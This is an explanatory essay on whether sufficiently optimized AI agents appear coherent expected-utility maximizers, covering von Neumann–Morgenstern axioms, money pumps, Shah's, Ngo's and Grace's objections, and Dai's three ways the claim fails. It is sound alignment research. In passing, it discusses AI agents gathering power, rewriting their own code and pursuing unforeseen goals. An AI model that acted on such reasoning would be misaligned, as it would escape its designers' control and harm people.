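# Wei Dai's three ways "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" can be false

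## What does "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" mean, and why believe it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the website Arbital that "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent". Roughly, this means that optimizing an agent strongly enough will remove the inconsistencies that people could have foreseen, so that from the outside it appears to maximize expected utility. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, responded in a 2019 LessWrong post. He disputed that the argument always holds, without rejecting it altogether, and named three ways its conclusion could be false.

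An agent here is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. An optimizing process shapes the agent by keeping changes that make it do better. The process can be training, evolution, a team of programmers, or the agent rewriting itself. A coherent agent has preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility and beliefs that satisfy the axioms of probability. If Yudkowsky is right, people can say something definite about how future machines will behave without knowing who will build them or how.

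### Expected utility and the four axioms

Expected utility is a way of scoring choices whose results are uncertain. Each possible outcome o gets a number U(o), its utility, and the score of an act A is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but the walker should leave the umbrella, because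 leaving it now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4. Choices under risk therefore depend on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order.

Those distances come from preferences among gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on this idea in 1944 and asked what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for such a scale to exist. Let A ≼ B mean "the agent finds B at least as good as A", A ~ B mean the agent is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)B} be a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their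 axioms as follows.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, some probability p makes {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p. A component that two lotteries share makes no difference to which of them is better.

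Each of these has critics. Many people deny that any probability of death is worth accepting for ten dollars, which would violate continuity, although the same people will accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Completeness looks doubtful when the options differ in kind, because it isn't obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

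Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u.

The proof constructs a utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For every outcome in between, continuity guarantees a lottery between the best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent, which leaves a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in it is the original lottery's expected utility,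 and an agent that prefers the best outcome to the worst wants that chance to be as large as possible.

The theorem covers only lotteries whose probabilities are given, like tickets in a draw. A mountaineer judging the weather has to estimate the probabilities herself. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory extends the result to such cases by deriving the agent's beliefs, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. The result shows that one can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility, but not that anything inside the agent computes a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can also describe the same agent as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and failing to maximize expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an objection to Yudkowsky's thesis on this kind of freedom in describing agents.

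### What an incoherent agent loses

Nothing so far requires an agent to satisfy the axioms. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky asked why expected utility, which is in all the textbooks, should be the best way to decide in every circumstance. His answer, there and in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, is based on what happens to agents that depart from it.

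Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to a city it prefers to its current one. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 to reach San Francisco, another $50 to reach San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end up where it started, and may be ready to repeat the trip. Each ride made sense by the agent's own preferences, but the whole trip is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, staying put) is never worse and is sometimes better. The $150 counts as a loss only if the agent has consistent preferences about money or what money buys.

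Yudkowsky credits an earlier version of this idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro's own presentation of the idea, defines exploitation as a loss of resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits an agent in this way a money pump.

The taxi passenger never looks ahead, though. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) addresses this weakness. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality, so a convincing money pump has to work on a victim who knows every offer in advance. The simple version fails because a passenger who can see all three rides coming knows that from San Jose it would pay to return to Berkeley, so it gets out in San Francisco and stays there.

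Gustafsson's repair reorders the offers. In the taxi version, the agent is in Berkeley and gets up to three offers, which end as soon as it accepts one: first, to pay a small fee and stay in Berkeley; second, to go to San Jose; third, to go to San Francisco. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the third offer, since it prefers San Francisco to Berkeley. The second offer is therefore a choice between San Jose and San Francisco, and it would take San Jose. That makes the first offer a choice between San Jose and Berkeley minus the fee, and if the fee is small enough, it prefers Berkeley. It therefore pays the fee, even though it could have stayed in Berkeley for free by turning down all three offers.

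According to Gustafsson, there are compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost" a money pump against violations of continuity. The case for the axioms is therefore strong, but weaker for continuity than for the other three.

Yudkowsky's other example concerns independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B), but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 10% chance of $1 million (2A). This is a simplified form of the French economist Maurice Allais's paradox. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 10% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 90% chance of getting nothing, so by independence the two choices should match. If $0 has utility 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m), and the second requires 0.09 · u($5m) > 0.1 · u($1m), which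 is the opposite.

Yudkowsky shows that choosing this way can lose money, though plenty of people see nothing wrong with it. He adds a switch that determines which gamble of the second pair the agent will get. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a penny to move it to B. Two ten-sided dice decide the prize, and the first comes up 9, the only result that still allows the agent to win anything. The agent now faces the first pair, a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. If it had left the switch alone, it would have the same gamble and two more cents. If the first die shows any other number, the agent wins nothing whichever way the switch is set, and it has lost the first penny.

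One could escape by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson finds that this reply has its own problems when spelled out in detail.

### From losses to appearances

None of this yet concerns what kinds of agent will exist. Economists have shown in laboratory experiments that people have inconsistent preferences, and people still get by. The argument on Arbital therefore also needs the premise that sufficiently strong and general optimization pressure tends to remove behaviour that is clearly worse than some visible alternative.

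The pressure can come from several directions. An agent that is a jumble of shifting drives may still notice that it has wasted $150 on taxis and change its behaviour. Its programmers may notice first, since they don't want to pay for the rides. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so it would favour a policy that skips the circular trip, as would a fitness criterion. It is enough that particular losses register as losses, even if nobody involved has heard of von Neumann or regards inconsistency as a fault. Yudkowsky adds the conditions that other things are equal and that the fix is available "at a reasonable computational cost".

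The second condition matters because no real agent has the resources to be perfectly coherent. Yudkowsky gives an example in which A is a theorem and B is a lemma that makes A much easier to prove. By the laws of probability, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. A capable but finite agent, asked how likely A is, may give a modest probability. Asked later about "A and B", it may give a higher one if the mention of B helps it find the proof. The agent has received no new evidence about the world. It never rated "A and B" above A at any one moment, but an observer comparing the two answers could fairly say that it had contradicted itself.

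So no finite agent is coherent, which is why the claim says "appear". Yudkowsky sees two ways to make that word precise. The first is that there may be some bounded version of rationality, including a theory of how to be uncertain about logic and mathematics, that advanced agents will strictly obey as far as people can tell. He finds this plausible but concedes that the bounded theory is largely missing. The second, more modest version is that people will not be able to name in advance a specific large violation that the agent will commit. He wants any practical conclusions to rest on this version. His reasoning is that a blunder simple enough for a human to foresee is easy enough for the agent to avoid, and one big enough for a human to care about hurts the agent enough to be worth avoiding.

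This second version compares the agent with the people watching it. The thesis can hold even if an advanced agent has many inconsistencies, as long as they are too subtle for anyone to predict. Finding a contradiction afterwards doesn't refute it either, since that is easier than predicting where the contradiction will be. It would count against the thesis if people correctly predicted a damaging inconsistency in a highly optimized agent.

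In the last step of the argument, Yudkowsky moves from "we cannot predict any particular violation" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent". He calls this an assumption and says he does not yet see a relevant case where it would fail, but he acknowledges that such a case would leave a gap in the argument.

### Yudkowsky's own exceptions, and his odds

He allows for quite a few other holes. In the one closest to Dai's later post, some kind of optimization pressure might be enough to produce a very capable agent, yet be certain to fail to remove one particular form of incoherence. The agent may then modify itself, so the incoherence would last only if the agent's own optimization also left it in place.

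An incoherence might also be harmless to the agent. Removing it would then not be worth even a trivial amount of computing, and people might predict it quite reliably. But nobody could exploit it to push the agent into an outcome it likes less, or to make it use up resources it would otherwise have kept.

Humans have not been thinking about decisions for very long, and there may in principle be a better theory than expected utility that violates the usual axioms. Yudkowsky replies that this possibility would not help anyone predict a specific lapse in coherence, because they would have to know what the better theory was, and following it would have to lead to something like driving in circles around the San Francisco Bay. The thesis is not meant to cover every possible mind, and he expects, with high probability, that at least some possible minds are highly optimized and still depart systematically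 from expected utility.

The remaining exception is an agent that is powerful without being highly optimized. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to think this unlikely, each sufficient on its own. The practical ways to produce a powerful agent tend to involve a great deal of optimization, and an agent that became powerful some other way would probably go on to optimize itself. To avoid both, someone would have to run known algorithms with enormous computing power and then somehow prevent the result from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky and alexei think the prevention would be harder. One commenter on the forum found the distinction puzzling, since known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, are often highly optimized already. This is a fair objection to the wording, but the argument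 seems to need optimization pressure on the agent's behaviour across many kinds of situation, which a highly optimized component does not guarantee.

Yudkowsky also gave 85% confidence to the coherence thesis and 75% to the companion claim that relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized. The copies of the two pages now online do not show these figures, which forum commenters reported. One commenter could not tell whether the 85% was the chance that a fully general argument is sound or an expectation that most optimized agents will fit the pattern and some will not. The remark about the variety of possible minds favours the second reading. If the 85% assumes strong optimization, multiplying the two figures gives about a 64% chance that a relevant powerful agent will be highly optimized and appear coherent. That is a lower bound on the chance that a powerful agent will appear coherent,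 since it might do so without being highly optimized.

Given odds like these, the practical advice on Arbital is that people forecasting the behaviour of advanced agents in general should not picture them making specific, visible blunders like the one in the taxi example. The advice for people trying to build such agents safely is not to treat coherence as a "load bearing premise" without some further safeguard. If safety ever required a deliberately incoherent design, Yudkowsky thought it might be possible but difficult, because its builders would have to counter both the pressures that produce the agent and the pressures that the agent applies to itself.

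## Does the claim say anything, if all behaviour maximizes some utility function?

Yudkowsky's taxi passenger, who pays $150 to travel in a circle, is meant as a clear case of an agent that fails to maximize expected utility, but the passenger could be maximizing it if they like the ride. A utility function that scores whole itineraries can rank a paid round trip highest without violating any of the four axioms. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) generalized this into the objection that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, so learning that an agent maximizes one gives us no information about what it will do.

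### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah was answering a short argument for worrying about AI: if Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligent agent will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer, and expected-utility maximizers are dangerous, so superintelligence is too. Shah accepts the first step and disputes the second. He thinks the danger comes from goal-directed agents, which behave as if they were trying to bring about some outcome. He relies on an intuitive understanding of "goal-directed" and doesn't define it.

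Suppose we know an agent's policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of states and actions. Shah defines a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and no other behaviour scores higher. A robot that constantly twitches is an example. The function gives 1 for twitching after any history and 0 for everything else, so over ten steps the robot scores 10. If it stopped once to pick up a cup, it would score 9. The robot is therefore a perfect expected-utility maximizer, although it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. A machine that was trying to do that might gather resources to protect itself from breaking down. A random-number generator driving some motors will not. If it breaks, the function that fits its behaviour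 gives 1 to breaking at that moment.

The construction needs a small change if the agent's run can end early. If a policy walks a robot off a cliff at the third of ten steps, the robot scores 3. It would score 9 if it refused that one step and safely followed the policy for the remaining seven, so walking off the cliff would no longer be optimal. A co-author of an earlier paper containing the same construction suggested giving the agent no further points once it departs from its policy. Shah replied that he had assumed the run never ends, in which case either version works.

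Shah's example is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, and the example has no lotteries because each action leads to a known next state. The main remaining requirement is transitivity, which is easy to satisfy by ranking the history that happened above the others. Shah later described the theorem as a way of writing choices down compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so describing an arbitrary set of choices between them means listing all 45. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Lotteries over those outcomes allow infinitely many choices, but if the choices satisfy the axioms, ten utilities determine all of them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those utilities are, and whether an AI is dangerous depends mostly on them.

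Shah concludes only that we cannot infer that an agent has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent. He answers the objection that a twitching robot is hardly intelligent by pointing out that a machine could contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose an action. He "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about people, or about the processes that produce agents, so the argument has to include it as a premise. He leaves open the possibility that people will build goal-directed agents. He also expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that fits inside a machine must be fairly simple. In a later comment, he wrote that he now saw a greater chance that deep reinforcement learning would produce general AI, and that this had moved him towards expecting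 powerful systems to be goal-directed.

Perhaps a fitting utility function means more when it helps someone predict the agent. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when modelling it as an expected-utility maximizer is the best way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test, because a program that models the whole world and picks whichever action maximizes the robot's utility function would predict it no more accurately than a much shorter program that prints "twitch" over and over. With a chess program, however, the easiest way to guess the next move is usually to ask what one would do to win.

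Shah thought the proposal proved too much if it was meant as an argument for AI risk, since many people find it easiest to predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something. He otherwise considered it compatible with his post, because it assumes goal-directedness. The proposal does seem better than asking whether any utility function fits the behaviour, since one always does.

### Ngo's choice between states and histories

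Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, looked for a version of Yudkowsky's claim that would escape the objection. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences among hypothetical lotteries at one moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim concerns an agent's observed behaviour over time. Applying the axioms to that behaviour requires a definition of "outcome", and Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds problems with both obvious definitions.

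If outcomes are states of the world at one moment, the taxi passenger who pays to leave a city and then to come back looks incoherent, but so do people with reasonable aims. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. These preferences are about histories, and a definition that forbids them is too strict.

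The argument may also fail to show that the traveller is inconsistent, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. At the very least, the traveller is older and remembers the trip. Similarly, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later seems inconsistent, but by the second offer they remember refusing the first. People ignore such differences because they think them trivial, but no theorem requires an agent to agree.

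If outcomes are whole histories, the author and the musician count as coherent, but so does every other agent, for the reason Shah gave. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead use Shah's openly informal notion of goal-directedness. He later lost confidence in the details of his two definitions and rewrote the post, but kept its conclusion.

### Dai's coarser outcomes

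In a comment on Ngo's post, Wei Dai explained how he thought the argument could be rescued. His own post on the three ways builds on this comment. Since Yudkowsky's argument relies on losses that optimizing processes register, Dai proposed making outcomes only as fine-grained as those processes care about. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no optimizing process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Dai added that decision theorists often use "outcome" in roughly this way, for things people might care about.

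A robot that makes three random twitches, each to the left or to the right, has eight possible histories. If it twitches left, right, right, Shah's kind of utility function can give 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. Under Dai's definition, if the pattern doesn't matter to any optimizing process, all eight histories are one outcome and must have the same utility. This rules out the utility function that made left, right, right uniquely best.

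The robot is still coherent, though, because any pattern of twitches is as good as any other, so it does nothing worse than it could have done. Another example shows where the definition does have an effect, and what it still lacks. Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit an agent gets. After heads it gets a banana and pays a penny to swap it for an apple. After tails it gets an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana. If outcomes are histories, the agent is coherent, because it may prefer apples after heads and bananas after tails.

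Now suppose that no optimizing process cares how the coin fell, so that only the fruit and the penny count. The agent's choices require

U(apple, −1¢) ≥ U(banana) and U(banana, −1¢) ≥ U(apple).

Both hold if all four outcomes have the same utility. An agent that is indifferent between everything can do this, or anything else, without violating an axiom. So the coarser outcomes still exclude nothing by themselves. If we add that the agent would rather keep a penny than lose it, whichever fruit it has, we get

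U(apple) > U(apple, −1¢) ≥ U(banana) > U(banana, −1¢) ≥ U(apple),

which is impossible, since U(apple) can't be greater than itself. It takes both the coarser outcomes and the assumption about money to show that the agent is incoherent.

In his revised post, Ngo doubted that superintelligent machines would be indifferent about most of what they do, but thought that ruling out preferences with "too much" indifference would make the definition subjective. A commenter pointed out that under any continuous probability distribution over reward functions, the chance of drawing one with two equally good best histories is zero. This makes excluding such preferences seem less arbitrary, but a real agent's preferences aren't drawn at random, so we can learn little from this result about a particular machine.

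The missing assumption could concern the optimizing process instead of the agent. For example, a company that minds losing money has a reason to train the agent out of making the pointless swaps, whether or not the agent minds them. Ngo replied to Dai that once people use empirical facts to argue about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help very much.

Dai wasn't sure what larger point the repaired argument was meant to support. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky wanted to show that any intelligent agent must be an expected-utility maximizer. That would strongly constrain AI safety research, because researchers could then influence a superintelligence only through its utility function. Dai objected that this reading overlooked Yudkowsky's exception for agents that are intelligent without being highly optimized. Shah replied that Yudkowsky plainly thought the exception unlikely, and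 said he would bet on his own reading at even odds. He had linked to Yudkowsky's writings as the best explanation of a view he thought common in the community, and he wanted to debunk that view whoever held it. Dai answered that researchers should be careful not to attribute errors to colleagues who may not have made them.

On the text, Dai is right, but Shah's objection still applies to anyone who argues from intelligence alone.

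### A pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objected that Shah had argued about logical implication when what matters is probability. She agrees that coherence alone never reduces the probability of any behaviour to zero. It could still make some behaviours much more likely than others, so the claim can be worth making even if it isn't a theorem.

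Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't use the morning classes. An observer can always rationalize this, for example by supposing that the program likes prices whose prime factors have a larger sum. But suppose that internally the program just wants the user to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next. Then by its own preferences it is giving away money for nothing, so both the program and its makers have a reason to change it, however coherent its behaviour could be made to look.

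Grace admits that it isn't obvious what an "internal preference" is, apart from behaviour. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to go up a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay still, but the second is more likely to drive off once its couple settles the argument.

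Grace then asks where such changes would lead. If a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, she expects it to settle on something like twelve, rather than start caring about one exact sequence of trades or about riding a dolphin. It would want much the same things as before and waste less effort working against itself, so it would probably be more goal-directed. It is unlikely to become an agent devoted to one intricate pattern of twitches. These are guesses about tendencies, and Grace says she doesn't know how strong the tendencies are. Humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and something with no preferences at all might not be under any pressure to become coherent.

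Shah replied under the LessWrong copy of Grace's post that she had mistaken his target. He thought her argument worked for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but he doubted the step from "intelligent" to "cares about things". Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, where outcomes sometimes affect what a system does, from strongly having them, where the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She argued that coherence pushes agents from the weak kind towards the strong kind. Shah agreed that this made sense, though neither of them knew how strong the push was. Grace summarized this in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which describes a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that already have some minimal goal-directedness. Shah approved of the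 summary.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "imply", which Shah's title originally used. The title now uses "entail". Rob Bensinger suggested the change in the same discussion, because "imply" often means "make likely" in ordinary English.

That agreement does not answer Ngo's deeper objection. He wrote that he didn't know what it would mean for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximizer, and that nobody else did either. He compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Health points obviously have some connection to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a sound theory of health points would help greatly in deciding which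 patients to treat first. Ngo granted that, but not that it would help with designing the liver. His analogy counts against any attempt to infer an AI's design from its utility function. It seems less damaging to Grace's modest claim, since the makers of the gym program can notice that they are losing money without a theory of its preferences.

### What training adds

More recently, a commenter under Shah's post argued that the objection misses how the argument was supposed to work. An agent could have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes would remove that preference along with the trades. The fact that such a preference is possible is therefore no reason to expect it in practice.

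The reply was that this supplies the premise Shah had said was missing. The first part of the argument for danger is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do alarming things, such as gathering power. Shah's point was only that the argument needs the first part. "People will train it that way" is a perfectly good reason for an agent to care about outcomes, and the person replying thought developers were already doing this by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. The same person strongly expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but saw no proof that they must, and thought this gap was important for alignment research.

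Another commenter argued that Shah's title is false because current training approximately teaches systems to maximize reward, which is enough to make them goal-directed. The defender of the title answered that coherence arguments usually judge agents by their own preferences. One can instead define "better" as "better according to future outcomes", but then goal-directedness follows almost by definition.

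This seems right, and it shifts the dispute from decision theory to training. The philosopher Adam Bales similarly suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that, for general AI, it is at least sometimes more important to clarify what sort of goals, if any, a system is likely to develop than to have a formal model of how it decides.

Preferences about actions can be more useful than the twitching robot's. A LessWrong post from May 2026 describes a trading program that copies a profit-maximizing trader whenever the trader's next move is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. The program maximizes the expected value of a utility function that gives 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it, and it passes up any profit that requires an illegal trade. Training it would be harder than training the original trader, because profits come in daily but a court may take years to decide whether a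 trade was legal.

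## What are Dai's three ways the claim can be false?

Dai suggested coarser outcomes to give Yudkowsky's thesis enough content to be wrong. His post then names three ways it might be wrong: distributional shift, optimization for low compute, and optimization aimed at keeping the agent incoherent. He added that there might be others. He believed Yudkowsky had never intended the thesis to be airtight or true of every agent, and as evidence he quoted the Arbital caveat about optimization that overlooks some form of incoherence. He wrote that thinking about such failures was a useful way to frame some recent ideas in AI safety.

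An incoherence that survives the optimizing process may still not last. The agent, like the gym membership program, may have its own reason to remove it, and Grace adds that coherent agents may have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones. Dai's three ways mostly concern the process that produces the agent, so each leaves the question of whether the agent would later repair itself.

### Distributional shift

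Even a very powerful optimizing process can't train or test an agent in every environment, or on every sequence of inputs it might receive. Some processes also don't optimize for the agent's performance in many of those environments. Dai concludes that an agent may behave incoherently in a situation very different from those it was optimized for. Yudkowsky's argument requires optimization that is general as well as strong, and in these cases it isn't general enough.

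Suppose Yudkowsky's taxi passenger is trained for thousands of days in the San Francisco Bay Area and loses reward whenever it pays for rides that take it in a circle. The passenger could learn to check whether a chain of rides ends where it started, which would work anywhere. It could also learn never to take a taxi from San Jose to Berkeley, which might earn just as much reward in the Bay Area. A passenger that had learned only the San Jose rule might start paying for round trips again in Chicago, and no one could have predicted this from its training scores.

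Dai cites a related point by Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, about episodic reinforcement learning, in which a system goes through many separate episodes and receives a score for each. If a test episode is similar to the training episodes, Taylor expects the trained policy to act like a rational agent maximizing its expected score. If it didn't, a policy that did would have a higher expected score on the test. That policy would also have scored higher in training, so training would have selected it instead. This reasoning assumes that training finds the best-scoring policy. It also fails when the test is unlike the training, because a policy that does better on one may not do better on the other.

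Taylor focused on episodes because they provide many examples, which allows statistical guarantees about performance. Long-term plans provide far too few examples of success or failure for statistics alone to give similar guarantees. A plan covering several decades may therefore be a new situation even for an agent that never leaves familiar surroundings.

Dai's caveat is that optimization over a broad enough range of situations could produce an agent that explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes its expected value. Such an agent could remain coherent in a new environment, but its utility function might be highly unpredictable outside the range it was optimized for, because utility functions that match in every training situation can differ everywhere else.

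Dai considers humans a good example. They illustrate unpredictable goals, since people now devote their lives to things that didn't exist when humans evolved. But they are a weaker example of coherence, because their preferences are inconsistent in laboratory experiments.

If the caveat holds, Yudkowsky's thesis is still true despite the shift, but this offers little reassurance about safety. An agent that efficiently pursues a goal nobody foresaw could do far more harm than one that wastes its money paying to travel in circles in Chicago.

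An incoherent agent might repair itself after the shift if it still notices its losses and learns from them. But its ability to notice them also came from training and may not carry over, and learning from an irreversible mistake comes too late. In the discussion of Taylor's post, a commenter described an agent that keeps learning indefinitely. It follows one policy for about as long as it plans ahead, then uses the results to choose again. In the long run, no policy it could switch to would do noticeably better in expectation. The commenter conceded that this guarantee was much too weak for safety, because the agent would take far too long to learn.

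### Optimizing for low compute

An agent needs computing power to find and remove its own inconsistencies. If this takes a lot of computing power, Dai points out, the agent will often do better to tolerate some incoherent behaviour. Arbital's proviso about reasonable amounts of computation already allows for this. Yudkowsky assumes that a violation people would notice is also worth removing, but that depends on how often it happens and how much computing power it takes to prevent.

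To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the taxi passenger falls for the $150 round trip once in every 10,000 decisions, and a check before each decision would prevent this. The round trips cost an average of $150 / 10,000 = 1.5 cents per decision. If the check costs 2 cents, the passenger does better without it. If cheaper computing cuts the check to 0.2 cents, running it saves 1.3 cents per decision.

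A check is worth running when it costs less than the loss times the chance of the loss. At 0.2 cents per check, the agent should still ignore a $150 loss that happens less than once in 75,000 decisions. Cheaper computing therefore reduces the amount of incoherence worth tolerating, but not to zero.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the losses. At 2 cents, the check becomes worthwhile once the agent falls for the round trip more than once in 7,500 decisions. A dishonest taxi driver who discovered the weakness could easily make it happen that often. This partly supports Yudkowsky, because people can exploit an inconsistency they can predict, and exploitation makes it more worthwhile to remove.

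The safety proposal Dai has in mind comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) argues that stronger optimization can make an AI system safer, contrary to the common assumption that it makes AI more dangerous, if the task has limits in space, time and scope and the developers penalize both resource use and unintended effects. Optimizing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a load of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, because that ability would use resources without improving its translations.

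Developers can strengthen this effect by setting a high price on computing during optimization. The system then has less capacity to model the world or make plans beyond its task, including plans that achieve a poorly specified goal in a harmful and unexpected way. Drexler notes that developers can choose the price to shape the system, so it need not match the market price.

Drexler's argument is about missing abilities, which are different from incoherence. A translation system with no view about taxis isn't contradicting itself. Dai's application of the idea still seems reasonable, because a system needs some capacity for modelling and planning to check whether its decisions are consistent, and a high price on computing also discourages that capacity.

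Dai's caveat is that the economic cost of computing will keep falling, eventually to very low levels. Incoherence would then remain worthwhile only if developers made their AIs treat computing as more expensive than it is. In the example, a designer who keeps charging the AI 2 cents for safety leaves out a check that really costs 0.2 cents. This gives up 1.3 cents per decision, or $13,000 over a million decisions, which a rival who uses the real price would keep. The rival gets all of the benefit of a more competitive AI but bears only part of the risk, so Dai doubts that safety concerns would be enough to restrain a mostly selfish designer. If everyone else were treating cheap computing as expensive, the first to stop would gain a huge advantage.

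Drexler is more optimistic about competition. Competitive systems must deliver results with limited time and resources, so optimization will tend to exclude abilities that use a lot of resources and don't help with the task. He writes that the optimized components of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is compatible with Dai's caveat, because competition discourages planning that isn't worth the resources it uses but encourages a check that saves 1.3 cents every time. Drexler presents his measures as options for developers to consider in light of experience, and doesn't claim that any one of them will be necessary or sufficient.

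Whether the agent would add the check itself depends partly on what the check costs it. If the developers charged 2 cents during training but the finished agent pays only 0.2 cents, the agent has a reason to add the check. A narrow system might be unable to do so, since working out how to modify itself also takes planning. In Drexler's model, AI systems don't need to improve themselves, because separate development systems, guided by people, build and upgrade them. An incoherence seems much harder to preserve if the agent has broad abilities, works for long periods and can rewrite its own code.

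### An optimizing process that wants incoherence

The optimizing process that produces an agent may itself be incoherent. Dai is thinking mainly of human programmers, who may not know how to become coherent or how to produce a coherent agent in an acceptable or safe way. They can also want their AI to stay incoherent, which contradicts Yudkowsky's assumption that whoever shapes an agent will treat its incoherence as a problem to fix.

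Dai's example is a proposal by Peter Eckersley, a researcher at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function, or any other complete ranking of outcomes. He relies on proofs that no such ranking can satisfy all of our strong ethical intuitions. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions for comparing populations, other things being equal:

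- Quality: there is some perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose welfare is positive doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any three levels of welfare and a group of people at the highest. There is a larger group at the lowest level such that moving everyone in both groups to the middle level would be at least as good.
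- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.

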